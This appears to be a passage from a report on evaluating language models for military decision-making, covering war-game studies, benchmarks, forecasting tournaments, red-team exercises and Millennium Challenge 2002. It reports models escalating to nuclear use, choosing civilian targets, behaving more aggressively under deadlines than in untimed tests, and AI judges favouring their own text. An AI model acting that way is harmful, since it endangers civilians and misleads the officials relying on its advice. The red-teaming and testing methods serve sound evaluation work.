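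The breadth of a language model's training text could still help. A forecasting model trained on death counts has no data on paragliders, but a language model's training text probably includes accounts of the German gliders that landed on a Belgian fort in 1940. If someone asks the language model how fighters might cross a guarded fence, its answer may well include gliders. But to give a useful warning, it would also have to rate this method as more likely than dozens of others, and few experiments have tested whether language models can do this.

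### War games between language models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a game with eight invented countries, all run by the same model in each game. Over 14 simulated days, each country could send messages and take up to three other actions a day from a list of 27, which ranged from trade agreements to a full nuclear attack. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm. Each model played ten games from each of three starting points: a neutral one, one after an invasion and one after a cyberattack.

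The researchers scored every action, from −2 for a conciliatory step to 60 for a nuclear attack. In the game with a neutral start, GPT-3.5's average score per country rose from 10.15 to 26.02. None of the five models showed a statistically significant fall in score from any starting point. Nuclear attacks made up 7.08 per cent of GPT-4-Base's actions in the neutral game, 0.21 per cent of GPT-3.5's, and none of GPT-4's or Claude 2.0's. When GPT-4-Base had to give its reasoning before proposing a defence agreement and peace talks, it once produced the opening text of *Star Wars*, which shows that a model can draw nonsense as well as ideas from broad training text.

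Developers have since replaced all five models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash by having pairs of models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources and fear of a first strike. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

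On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Neither model saw the other's choices until both had moved. They chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which were presented as descriptions without numbers. Occasionally the software replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to simulate an accident, and only the model whose action was replaced was told that it was accidental.

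At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). In 16 games (76 per cent), at least one side threatened strategic nuclear strikes, which are aimed at the other side's homeland.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
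| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages match counts out of 14, because each model played 12 games against rivals and both sides of one game against itself. GPT-5.2's 14 per cent is therefore two cases. In both, the accident rule turned a less severe choice into all-out war, whereas Gemini chose it deliberately once.

No model in Payne's game ever chose any of the eight options that made a concession, even a minimal one. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. No people played the game, so it cannot show how far the models differ from human leaders with the same 30 options. Rivera and colleagues noted that people in similar games tend to act more cautiously than the models in their study did.

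Deadlines seemed to affect GPT-5.2's play a great deal. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. If its six wins had been spread at random over the 12 games, the chance of all six falling in games with a deadline would have been about 3 per cent. Payne pointed out that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. A buyer who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would still have thought it much more cautious than it was in games with them.

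### Training text or game objectives

Researchers disagree about why the models escalate. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point to the text the models were trained on. The best-known books on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a war after limited nuclear use. A model trained on this material therefore has far more arguments for escalation to imitate than for backing down. Rivera and colleagues suggested a similar explanation in 2024 but said it still needed testing.

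League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the design of the games causes the escalation. They had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own agendas and avoided war despite some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. The players used nuclear weapons only in the third version, which gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms.

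League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say that their results cannot settle the question. After three games without nuclear use, for example, the true rate of nuclear use could still be as high as 63 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, and League and Dawson do not know which difference mattered.

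The earlier experiments partly support both sides. When Rivera and colleagues removed the countries' goals, GPT-3.5 took significantly fewer violent and nuclear actions. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 did not, but they had taken very few to begin with. Average escalation scores did not change significantly for any of the three. In some of Payne's games, the instructions included a warning that a player's opportunity might not come again, and Claude repeated it as a reason to press its advantage.

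However, objectives cannot be the whole explanation, because different models behaved differently in the same scenario. In Payne's alliance scenario, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, although one side was slowly losing territory. Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic strikes in a 16-turn game of the same scenario. The training text does not easily explain this contrast either, since all three models presumably learned from the same classic books.

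Payne suspects that reinforcement learning from human feedback made GPT-5.2 more restrained. In this later stage of training, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce more of the kind they rate highly. If raters prefer diplomatic answers, the model may avoid escalation until a deadline makes defeat look certain without it. Payne acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. The high rate of nuclear attacks by GPT-4-Base, which had no such training, is consistent with this explanation, but that model was also worse at following instructions.

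An experiment would have to vary the training text and the objective independently to separate these explanations. Researchers could make three copies of one open model and train the first further on writing about coercion and deterrence, the second on an equal amount about negotiation and ending wars, and the third on unrelated text. Each copy would play the same crisis with no stated objective, when told to avoid war, and when told to win the dispute. Under each objective, it would play both by choosing moves from a menu and by writing its own, for a total of 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 conditions.

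If the three copies behaved alike and the objective changed how often they used nuclear weapons, League and Dawson's suspicion would be right, at least for that crisis. If the copies differed even with no stated objective, the text would matter too. Distinguishing a 30 per cent rate of nuclear use from a 50 per cent rate takes about 90 games per condition, with the usual 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, so the full experiment would need around 1,600 games. People should also play some of the games, because an order to win the dispute might make them escalate too.

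A ministry that buys a commercial model cannot change the text it was trained on, but it can test the model on the same simulated crisis with different objectives, and with or without a list of actions to choose from. A model that escalates only when told to win is still a problem, because governments in real disputes usually want to win, and their staff may well write that into the instructions.

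### Different answers to the same question

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, is the largest test of consistency. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control or the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by varying which country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models from American and Chinese developers answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

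In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers recommended threatening to use nuclear weapons rather than using them. Gemini recommended no escalation most often (58 per cent), but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often (1.9 per cent), so a single average would have hidden its most dangerous answers.

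All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, and at least four agreed on 67 per cent. On the remaining 33 per cent, at least two of the five differed from the most common answer. At least 18 per cent of all answers therefore differed from the most common answer to the same prompt (0.24 × 1/5 + 0.33 × 2/5). A minister who sees one confident recommendation cannot tell whether it is one of these less common answers. Her staff can ask the model five times, shuffle the order of the options as Jensen and colleagues did, and show her all five answers.

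Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. This could reflect a prejudice or a reasonable view of North Korea's position. The benchmark has no correct answers, so its results cannot show which. Three models also chose nuclear options more often when the prompt added that the state's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was a possible response. Whoever writes the briefing can therefore shift the advice without changing any other facts.

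### Instructions that reduce escalation

Users can also shift the advice in the other direction. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the neutral version of Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small open model. They changed its *temperature*, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable words, and tried short additions to its instructions. They ran ten games for each change.

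| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Told to weigh its objectives against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Told to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

A third addition to the instructions, a 50-word summary of research on escalation, cut the score by only 8 per cent. Nuclear attacks disappeared from all ten games with the instruction to think about de-escalation. Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature because users with no technical training can make these changes for free.

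Their result shows that part of the problem lies in how people use the models, but not that the advice improved. The game did not measure whether a country achieved its aims, so a model that gave in to every threat could have scored very well. In Payne's games without deadlines, GPT-5.2's restraint let opponents escalate safely, and the model lost every time. Lowering the temperature also makes answers more alike by favouring the most probable wording, which could remove an unusual idea that a planner needed to hear. Nobody has tested whether the same settings work as well on the much larger models that governments buy.

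### Tactics missing from the menu

Escalation and inconsistency are separate faults from failing to foresee a new tactic. A model's advice to a minister could be cautious and perfectly consistent, yet still rule out an attack by paraglider.

Two other tests cover more military detail. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real fighting since 1945. It scored each plan on its choice of targets, use of resources, timing and protection of the model's own forces, and checked whether the plan obeyed the laws of war. The models did much worse in complex terrain and when one side was far stronger. Plans from small models that can run on equipment in the field broke the laws of war in nearly 70 per cent of cases. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three models. All three chose civilian targets in some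 of the crises, and their tolerance of civilian casualties rose as the crises went on.

| Study | Escalation | Inconsistency | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Yes | Sudden jumps between turns | No |
| Payne | Yes | Effect of deadlines | Only the opponent's next move from a fixed list |
| Jensen and colleagues | Yes | Repeated answers | No |
| Elbaum and Panter | Yes | Spread between games | No |
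| Li and colleagues | No | Missing or contradictory reports | No |
| Drinkall | Harm to civilians | Differences between models | No |

A fixed list of actions rules out new tactics. The 27 actions in Rivera and colleagues' game include a blockade, a cyberattack and an invasion, but not arson, cutting a cable or bribing a criminal gang. The daily log also names the country behind each attack, so no country can act deniably. The models therefore could not have come up with the hybrid campaign that European governments have faced since 2022.

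The benchmarks also inherit some of the gaps in the conflict record. Li and colleagues drew their scenarios partly from Correlates of War and UCDP, and Jensen and colleagues drew theirs partly from Correlates of War's list of disputes. Only 12 of WARBENCH's 136 scenarios are hybrid, too few to measure a model's success rate with any precision. The 50 scenarios on insurgency and other asymmetric conflict are more informative, but each covers a single engagement in a limited area and doesn't test whether a model can judge what the enemy might try next year.

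Payne's experiment comes closest to testing foresight, because the models had to predict each other's moves. In games without deadlines, Claude's predictions were off by an average of 85 points on a scale that runs to 1,000. They failed when an opponent changed its behaviour. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to winning and thought GPT-5.2 was weak because it had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat. Claude predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened strategic strikes and won.

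This is the concept shift described earlier, in which a familiar sign stops meaning what it used to. Payne also describes GPT-5.2 surprising Gemini twice, but one case is weak evidence because Gemini predicted a nuclear threat and GPT-5.2 did choose a final nuclear warning, which the accident rule then turned into all-out war. The software also gave recent moves more weight in the models' memory, which may have encouraged them to expect similar moves.

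A direct test of a model's foresight would need free-form answers and real events. Every month, a ministry could give the model current reports on an adversary, ask for the ten methods of attack the ministry should worry about most, and store the answers unread. A team of analysts should make its own lists from the same reports. After a year, outside judges would compare both sets of lists with what happened. The limit of ten matters because a list of 200 methods would include nearly everything and be useless as a warning. A year with few incidents would provide little data, so several ministries might have to pool their results.

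### Forecasting against skilled people

The strongest evidence that language models can do more than repeat the past comes from forecasting tournaments, where they predict events that have not yet happened. In spring 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus ran a tournament for 173 AI forecasting bots, with 297 scored questions. Outside developers ran 111 of the bots, and Metaculus ran the rest. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see the professionals' answers. Many of the bots searched current news before forecasting, so they did not rely only on their training text.

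Metaculus combined the ten bots that did best on the other questions into a team and compared it with the team of professionals. A score of zero would have meant equal performance. The bots scored −1.25, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the difference between the teams was not statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03 and clearly lost. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

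This large improvement in less than a year weakens any general claim that language models cannot forecast, and any such claim based on tests from early 2025 needs rechecking. But Metaculus broke down its comparison by question format, not by subject, so it does not show how the bots did on geopolitics. Typical questions asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter or whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by a certain date.

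The format also makes surprises easier to anticipate than they are in practice. Somebody had already thought of each event and written a question about it, and all the answers became known within about five months. In 2023, a question about a mass assault from Gaza would have given analysts a possibility they otherwise had to think of themselves. Rare events also barely affect the result. If ten of the 99 questions had each concerned an attack with a 2 per cent chance, the expected number of attacks would have been only 0.2, and dismissing all of them would probably have barely hurt a bot's score.

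Metaculus told its own bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This advice suits a tournament of ordinary questions but is risky for a government worried about a first attack. None of these bots made the top ten, so the instruction does not explain the winning team's score. Scoring nearly as well as professional forecasters also proves little about predicting surprise attacks, since nobody has shown that the professionals can foresee those either.

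### Past crises and the problem of recall

Evaluators can compare a model's advice on a famous crisis with the known outcome, but the model may know the outcome too. In October 1962 President Kennedy chose a naval blockade of Cuba over an air strike, and the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles. Many books and articles describe these events, so a model that recommends a blockade may have weighed the options or may be repeating what Kennedy did. Similarly, a model trained on text from after October 2023 can describe Hamas's attack on Israel that month in detail, so asking it to predict the attack is worthless as a test.

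Changing the names helps only a little, because two superpowers, an island and a set of missile sites are easy to recognise as the Cuban Missile Crisis. Li and colleagues disguised the countries, places and weapons in their scenarios, then gave models the beginning of each scenario and checked whether the continuation closely matched the historical record. They then applied a statistical test for memorised text and discarded any scenario that failed either check. The statistical test needs the probability a model gives to each word, so it worked only on open models. Both checks can miss a model that has learned how a battle ended but does not reproduce the wording. Jensen and colleagues instead rewrote their source material until it no longer described any particular case.

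A buyer can check whether a model is recalling a past case by changing the fact that the historical decision depended on. In an altered Cuban missile crisis, for example, the island might already have every missile, warhead and fuel tank it needs, so a blockade would keep nothing out. One could still argue for a blockade as a way to apply pressure, but a model that recommends one to stop further deliveries is repeating the historical reasoning despite the changed fact.

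The other safeguard is to use crises that began after the model's training ended, with its access to later news switched off, but there will be few of them. If a model gave good advice on 17 of 20 older crises and six of ten recent ones, the gap might be due to the model remembering how the older crises ended, but a difference at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about one time in seven. Recent cases also stop being usable for this test whenever the supplier updates the model, because the new version may have learned how they ended.

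## Running a red-team exercise against the model

There are few new crises on which to test a model, but a ministry can invent some with a *red team*, a group told to think and act as the adversary or to find out how a plan or model fails. The team devises attacks, other people work out what signs each attack would produce, and staff enter those signs into the model as if they were real reports.

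A red-team exercise tests whether the model's estimate rises once an unfamiliar attack is under way, and whether anybody notices if it doesn't. It can't show how likely an attack is. A model that gives each of 50 feasible attacks a 1 per cent chance may be right about all of them.

### The procedure, in order

1. Choose the decision under test. "Is the model any good?" is too vague. "Would we have sent guards to the ports in time?" has an answer, and it covers the people and rules around the model too. The ministry should write down in advance what counts as a miss.

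2. Recruit people who did not build, buy or promote the model and who do not report to its owners. Regional specialists know how the neighbour thinks, while harbour pilots, engineers and detectives know what else could go wrong. A separate group, also independent of the owners, should judge the results.

3. Tell the team what the training record covers, including the wars, years, columns and filters. This gives it no unfair advantage, since a real adversary can read the public codebooks. If the neighbour could buy the same model, the team should also be able to query a copy.

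4. Ask for plans that outside experts find feasible and the model rates unlikely. The experts check whether the neighbour has the people, money and equipment. They can be wrong, as the Israeli officers were who thought Hamas's plan beyond its abilities, so a plan should stay in if two experts out of five consider it feasible.

5. Run the plans. Somebody outside the team turns each plan into dated reports with gaps and false leads, because a team that writes its own clues may leave none. The usual staff work at their usual pace on a separate copy of the system, so that no invented report reaches the real one. They also get periods in which nothing happens. Otherwise a model that always raised the alarm would get full marks.

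6. Record what the model missed, how confident it was and whether its users noticed. Staff should write down their own estimate before they see the model's. If an officer starts at 30 per cent and drops to 5 after reading the model's figure, the model has made the warning worse.

7. Repair the model, then retest it on fresh plans, preferably from new people. A good score on the old plans may only show that the model has memorised them, much as KataGo learned to beat one attack but remained vulnerable to variations on it.

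### An invented example with eight plans

The ministry's model estimates the chance of an attack by the hostile neighbour within three months, and alerts the minister when the estimate reaches 15 per cent. The decision under test is whether to put extra guards on the border, ports and depots. The red team writes eight plans.

| Plan | Model's highest estimate before the attack | Alarm | Staff noticed anyway | Reason for the miss |
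|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion straight from a routine exercise | 11% | No | Yes | Troop numbers looked normal |
| Ship's anchor cuts two sea cables | 2% | No | No | No data on cables |
| Hired criminals burn fuel depots | 2% | No | Yes | A filter removed police reports |
| Soldiers without insignia cross the border | 18% | Yes | – | – |
| False reports of a bank failure, with a cyberattack | 3% | No | No | No data on banks |
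| Fishing boats land men on a small island | 6% | No | Yes | Model ignores civilian boats |
| Blockade presented as safety inspections | 16% | Yes | – | – |
| Missile strike without mobilisation | 9% | No | No | Model expects troops to move first |

The model missed six attacks. Staff caught three of them, so the ministry missed three. The reasons in the last column matter more than the totals because each needs a different repair. A developer can remove the filter in an afternoon. For the cable plan, the fault may lie with whoever used an invasion forecast to decide about guarding ports.

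Lowering the alarm level to 5 per cent would have caught three more attacks. But if it also raised false alarms in five of 12 quiet periods, the minister would soon stop reading the alerts.

Eight plans say very little about a failure rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval for six misses out of eight runs from 35 to 97 per cent, and for the ministry's three it runs from 9 to 76. Even a perfect score would leave a lot of doubt. If a model catches all of n attacks, the highest miss rate p still compatible with that result at the 95 per cent level satisfies

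(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a model withstands all eight attacks in an exercise, its failure rate could still be as high as 31 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To claim a rate below 5 per cent at the same confidence, a supplier must show that the model withstood 59 attacks without a failure. A claim of below 1 per cent requires 299.

These figures also assume that the plans are independent of each other and represent what the neighbour might try. But a red team picks plans the model rates unlikely, and one team's ideas tend to resemble each other, so six out of eight is not a reliable estimate of how often the model would fail in a real conflict. One well-documented miss is still enough to refute a supplier's claim that the model would catch any attack on the ports.

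After the repair, the model misses two of eight fresh plans instead of six. A drop at least that large would happen by chance about 7 per cent of the time even if the repair had done nothing, so the ministry should run more plans before announcing success.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

The United States ran a far larger exercise against an opposing force in July and August 2002. Congress ordered it, according to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*. It cost $250 million and involved about 13,500 participants and 42 linked computer models, according to Myers (2002) in *Millennium Challenge 2002*. In a scenario set in 2007, the American side, Blue, was to defeat a regional enemy, Red.

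Blue's commanders relied on an "operational net assessment", an analysis of the enemy's military, political and economic systems that was meant to show them where to strike and what would follow. Although people compiled it, it served a similar purpose to an AI model, and Red's play exposed similar faults.

Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red. His account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), stayed secret until 2024. He knew that the Americans could intercept phone and radio traffic, so he sent his most sensitive messages by courier and had control towers signal to aircraft with lights. The intelligence staff who ran the simulation assumed that Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones once Blue had bombed its main network. According to Van Riper, Blue's database already described how Red communicated, so more data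 would not have helped.

There were also signs of an attack. According to a written assessment in mid-July, Red seemed to be practising missile attacks that would reach an important American ship from several directions almost at once. On 26 July Red rehearsed with about two-thirds of the aircraft it planned to use, and Van Riper saw no reaction. Blue had issued an ultimatum that expired the next day. As more American ships entered the Gulf, Van Riper struck first with a combined surface, air and missile attack.

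The attack sank much of the fleet. Van Riper wrote that his small boats, fishing fleet and captured freighters had "minimal effects". But the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024) repeats the popular version, in which an enemy attacking from commercial ships and by other unconventional means won in ten minutes. The assumptions his attack exposed were mostly about timing and who would shoot first.

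A retired naval officer who assessed the damage found that the losses included major warships. But the exercise's control group ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper wrote that the group had worked backwards from the number of ships Blue needed to carry on.

Other limits on Red had begun before the fighting started. The scenario skipped 17 days in which Red had planned to lay mines and attack arriving ships. Red could not start a significant attack between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m., and one version of the night rules let Blue's ground forces, but not Red's, start a fight. From 29 July, the exercise director sent instructions to Van Riper's chief of staff instead of to Van Riper. The director also barred chemical weapons, and the control staff prepared to switch off an air-defence unit near the paratroopers' flight path. On 5 August,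 the control group told Red to script a surrender on two of the four disputed islands because Blue could not gather enough force to take all four.

In the most damaging intervention, the control group told Blue where Red's commander was every day until his scheduled death on 9 August, because Blue's sensors could not find him in the simulation. This undermined the exercise's purpose of testing whether Blue could understand its enemy. Van Riper concluded that the organisers could only present the event as training.

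General W. F. Kernan, who headed the command responsible for Millennium Challenge, defended it at a September press briefing recorded in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said Van Riper had judged an experiment as though it were an exercise. Real troops and aircraft were taking part, and the transport planes were available for only 36 hours. If Red had contaminated the landing area with chemicals, a real commander would have waited, but the organisers could not.

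Kernan agreed that Red had sunk the fleet, but he blamed the simulation. Real ships had to use approved training lanes close to shore, and the software moved the simulated ships to match them, well inside the Navy's normal fighting distance. The simulated ships' defences had also started firing at civilian traffic, so the organisers had switched some of those defences off. He emphatically denied that anyone had fixed the outcome.

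His explanation seriously weakens the claim that a real fleet would have been sunk the same way. It doesn't make Blue's later successes more credible, because they came from the same simulation with more interference. Kernan himself said that simulated forces are easy to reset and run again. The obvious response to the sinking was to move the ships back over the horizon, restore their defences and let Red attack several more times, without keeping real aircraft waiting on a runway.

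Myers, an analyst at Kernan's command, reported that most participants judged the event a success. An outside review, the Defense Science Board's *Phase I Report of the DSB Task Force on Joint Experimentation* (2003), praised the new joint headquarters and planning tools. But the task force had trouble working out what the operational net assessment consisted of, and couldn't tell how far the exercise had played attempts to keep American forces out of the region, one of Red's three main strategies. The reviewers saw only short presentations of the results and did not examine how the organisers had run the event.

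A ministry can avoid much of this argument by letting the red team play freely first, on computers or on paper, and holding any scripted training afterwards. It should log every restriction and how it affects the findings, as Van Riper did. He rated some of the restrictions on his team as minor, which makes his complaints about the others more credible.

### Who decides whether an attack worked

In Millennium Challenge, the control group could overrule both the software and a naval expert. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) cites the wargaming specialist Stephen Downes-Martin, who calls the adjudicator, the person who rules on each move, "the dominant player" because the adjudicator controls the reality everyone else sees. *Rigid* adjudication settles each move by fixed rules, *free* adjudication relies on the adjudicator's judgement, and *semi-rigid* adjudication starts from the rules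 but lets the adjudicator adjust the result.

Epstein compared these methods on 378 actions from nine games, using AI models as judges. Players stated their own chance of success, which the rules converted into a target on a 20-sided die. A claimed chance of 60 per cent gave a target of (100 − 60) / 5 + 1 = 9. The player then added a bonus to the roll, based on the arguments for and against the action. In one case, a roll of 10 plus a bonus of 2 gave 12, and the action succeeded. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the same action freely, it set the target at 12 with no bonus, so the same roll failed.

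On a second run with the same dice, the semi-rigid judges changed 3 to 6 per cent of their own outcomes and the free judges changed 14 to 16 per cent. A panel of four AI judges changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes. Most of these changes cancelled out, so the number of successes rose by only eight, and comparing totals alone would have missed most of the changes.

These results come from a preprint about one scenario with scripted players, and they measure consistency, not accuracy. Epstein's rigid rules always gave the same answer, but a red team could have skewed the result by claiming better odds. If judges not bound by such rules were as inconsistent in the ministry's exercise as in the preprint, a second judging would reverse about one of its eight results.

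The ministry can limit the damage by using adjudicators only where it has to. It can check the record to see whether the model passed 15 per cent. But it needs a ruling on whether extra guards would have stopped the fishing boats, and two people should make that ruling separately, with written reasons. If they disagree, the minister should hear about the disagreement as well as the score.

### AI as the adversary

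Red teams are expensive, and the same few experts tend to sit on them. James Moorhouse, a wargaming practitioner, wrote in Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026) that organisers can normally afford one or two runs of a human game, whereas AI players can repeat a scenario thousands of times. He also warned that AI models produce plausible but wrong rulings.

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game that George Mason University's National Security Institute ran in November 2025 with an AI model as the adversary. In the scenario, Russia anchors a drilling platform in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard, with a naval escort. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries played the alliance. An off-the-shelf chatbot, which the report calls ChatGPT 4.0, played Russia over five turns. Its instructions assigned weights to Russian institutions,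 with the largest for Putin's regime, and penalised escalation. A gamemaster checked its moves only for obvious errors.

The AI kept up steady pressure without open war. When Norway tried to board the platform, it sent armed coast guard ships, complained to the UN, banned Arctic oil exports, staged video footage and began deniable underwater operations. It also invented a legal basis for the Russian presence. Some of the attachés then wanted to press on, while others feared losing the argument in public. That result can show planners where the alliance might split, even if Russia would not make the same moves.

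The four Russia experts who reviewed the game thought the AI was too rational. It made no nuclear threats, never had Putin contact another leader directly, and ran a state without delays, corruption or bad information. Part of this came from the instructions, which penalised escalation and omitted Russian military intelligence. The AI also cited a maritime safety convention as the basis for a type of zone that the convention does not provide for, and offered Poland better terms on liquefied gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland.

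This was one game, and it used a model older than the GPT-5.2 that Payne tested, so newer models may make fewer factual errors. Wolfe had no human red team for comparison. The reviewers judged realism largely by what Russia had done before. That standard suits a training game, but it could count against the new tactics the ministry needs from a red team.

An AI red team may also share the blind spots of the model it tests, especially if both are language models trained on much the same text. Suppose there are 40 feasible attacks, of which the ministry's model would miss ten. A human team proposes 20 of them, including five that the model would miss. An AI team also proposes 20, but because it shares most of the model's blind spots, they include only one that the model would miss. In these tests, the model would miss 25 per cent of the human team's attacks but only 5 per cent of the AI team's.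 Running the AI team 300 times wouldn't help if it kept proposing the same 20 attacks.

The AI programs that attacked the Go system learned by playing against it, whereas a chatbot asked to play Russia mostly draws on what people have written about Russia. If a ministry can simulate an attack and score it automatically, an AI that searches by trial and error may find faults that people miss, though some will be in the simulation rather than in the model.

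For open-ended plans, the ministry should have people and an AI from a different developer each write a list, then compare how many plans on each list the model missed. An AI that writes plans should not also judge them. Epstein cites earlier research in which AI judges favoured their own text, and did so more strongly when they were better at recognising it.

### Whether red teams improve decisions

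Attackers can find faults that ordinary testing misses, as they did with KataGo. Van Riper's attack also revealed a flaw in the simulation that nobody had noticed.

The evidence that red-teaming leads to better decisions is much weaker. The Defense Science Board called for "aggressive and competent Red Teams" at every step of developing a military concept, but this was expert opinion, not a measurement. After Millennium Challenge, Kernan's command held back the operational net assessment for further work, but at the briefing he blamed immature tools and did not mention Red's attack. In the Arctic game, nobody checked whether the attachés decided better than they would have against a human opponent or with no opponent.

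A fair test of red-teaming would randomly give planning staffs either a red team's report or an ordinary review that took the same time. Both groups would then revise their plans, and a new red team would attack the revisions without knowing which group had written them. If ordinary review left 60 per cent of plans open to attack and red-teaming cut this to 40, detecting the difference reliably would take about 95 plans in each group. A single ministry would probably not have that many, but several allies could pool theirs if they agreed on the scoring first.

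## Stress-testing a recommendation across scenarios

A red-team exercise can reveal attacks that a model misses, but the ministry must still decide whether to follow the model's advice. Forecast accuracy alone can't settle this, because a forecast that is right nine times in ten can lead to disaster in the tenth case, and a wrong one sometimes leads to a sensible plan. In a *scenario stress test*, analysts check how a recommendation performs across deliberately varied futures, including ones the model rates unlikely. They ask how wrong the model would have to be before its advice became bad, rather than which future is most likely.

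### Three plans and three kinds of attack

Suppose the ministry is sure that the hostile neighbour will attack within a year but does not know how. The neighbour could launch a conventional invasion, use hybrid tactics such as cutting cables and burning depots, or combine the two. The ministry can prepare for invasion, prepare for sabotage, or split its effort. The table gives an invented loss for each pairing of attack and preparation, covering both the damage and the cost of preparing. The model assigns a 90 per cent chance to a conventional attack and 5 per cent each to a hybrid and a combined attack.

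| Plan | Conventional attack | Hybrid attack | Combined attack | Expected loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare for invasion | 10 | 80 | 60 | 16 | 60 |
| Prepare for sabotage | 90 | 20 | 70 | 85.5 | 80 |
| Split the effort | 35 | 35 | 45 | 35.5 | 25 |

The expected loss from preparing for invasion is 0.90 × 10 + 0.05 × 80 + 0.05 × 60 = 16. That is the lowest of the three, so a system that minimises expected loss recommends it.

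*Regret* is how much more the chosen option loses than the best option for the future that occurs. If the neighbour turns to sabotage, the best plan loses 20 and the invasion plan loses 80, so the invasion plan has a regret of 60. Splitting the effort never produces a regret above 25, so a minister who wants to limit her largest regret would split it.

To see how wrong the model must be, leave out the combined attack for a moment and call the chance of a hybrid attack h. Preparing for invasion and splitting do equally well when

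10(1 − h) + 80h = 35

This gives h = 25/70, or about 36 per cent. Splitting is the best plan between that level and about 79 per cent, above which preparing for sabotage is best. If a combined attack is also possible, with probability c, splitting beats preparing for invasion when 70h + 40c is greater than 25. With the model's probabilities, that sum is only 5.5. If hybrid and combined attacks were equally likely, each would need a probability above about 23 per cent for splitting to beat preparing for invasion.

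The minister now only has to judge whether the true chance could be 36 per cent, about seven times the model's estimate of 5 per cent. If the training data leave out sabotage because it killed nobody, the 5 per cent is little more than a guess, and 36 per cent is quite possible. If the model's forecasts of hybrid attacks have been well calibrated for years, such a large error is hard to believe.

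The losses need the same check, because people estimated them. With the model's probabilities, splitting would have the lower expected loss only if a hybrid attack caused a loss of more than 470, rather than the estimated 80, to a country prepared only for invasion.

### When each rule makes sense

Minimising expected loss makes sense when the ministry has tested the probabilities and can survive an occasional bad result. A coast guard that plans patrols every week will sometimes send them to the wrong place, but the losses average out. The rule also suits one-off decisions, provided the loss figures reflect how much worse a catastrophe is than a setback. It becomes unreliable when nobody has good grounds for the probabilities, such as an estimate of 90 per cent.

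Limiting the largest regret requires no probabilities, so it suits a decision about an unprecedented attack that could do irreparable damage. In this example, it adds 19.5 to the expected loss if the model is right. Splitting the preparations is also safer if the neighbour can watch them and choose its attack accordingly, because the worst possible loss is 45, compared with 80 for preparing for invasion and 90 for preparing for sabotage.

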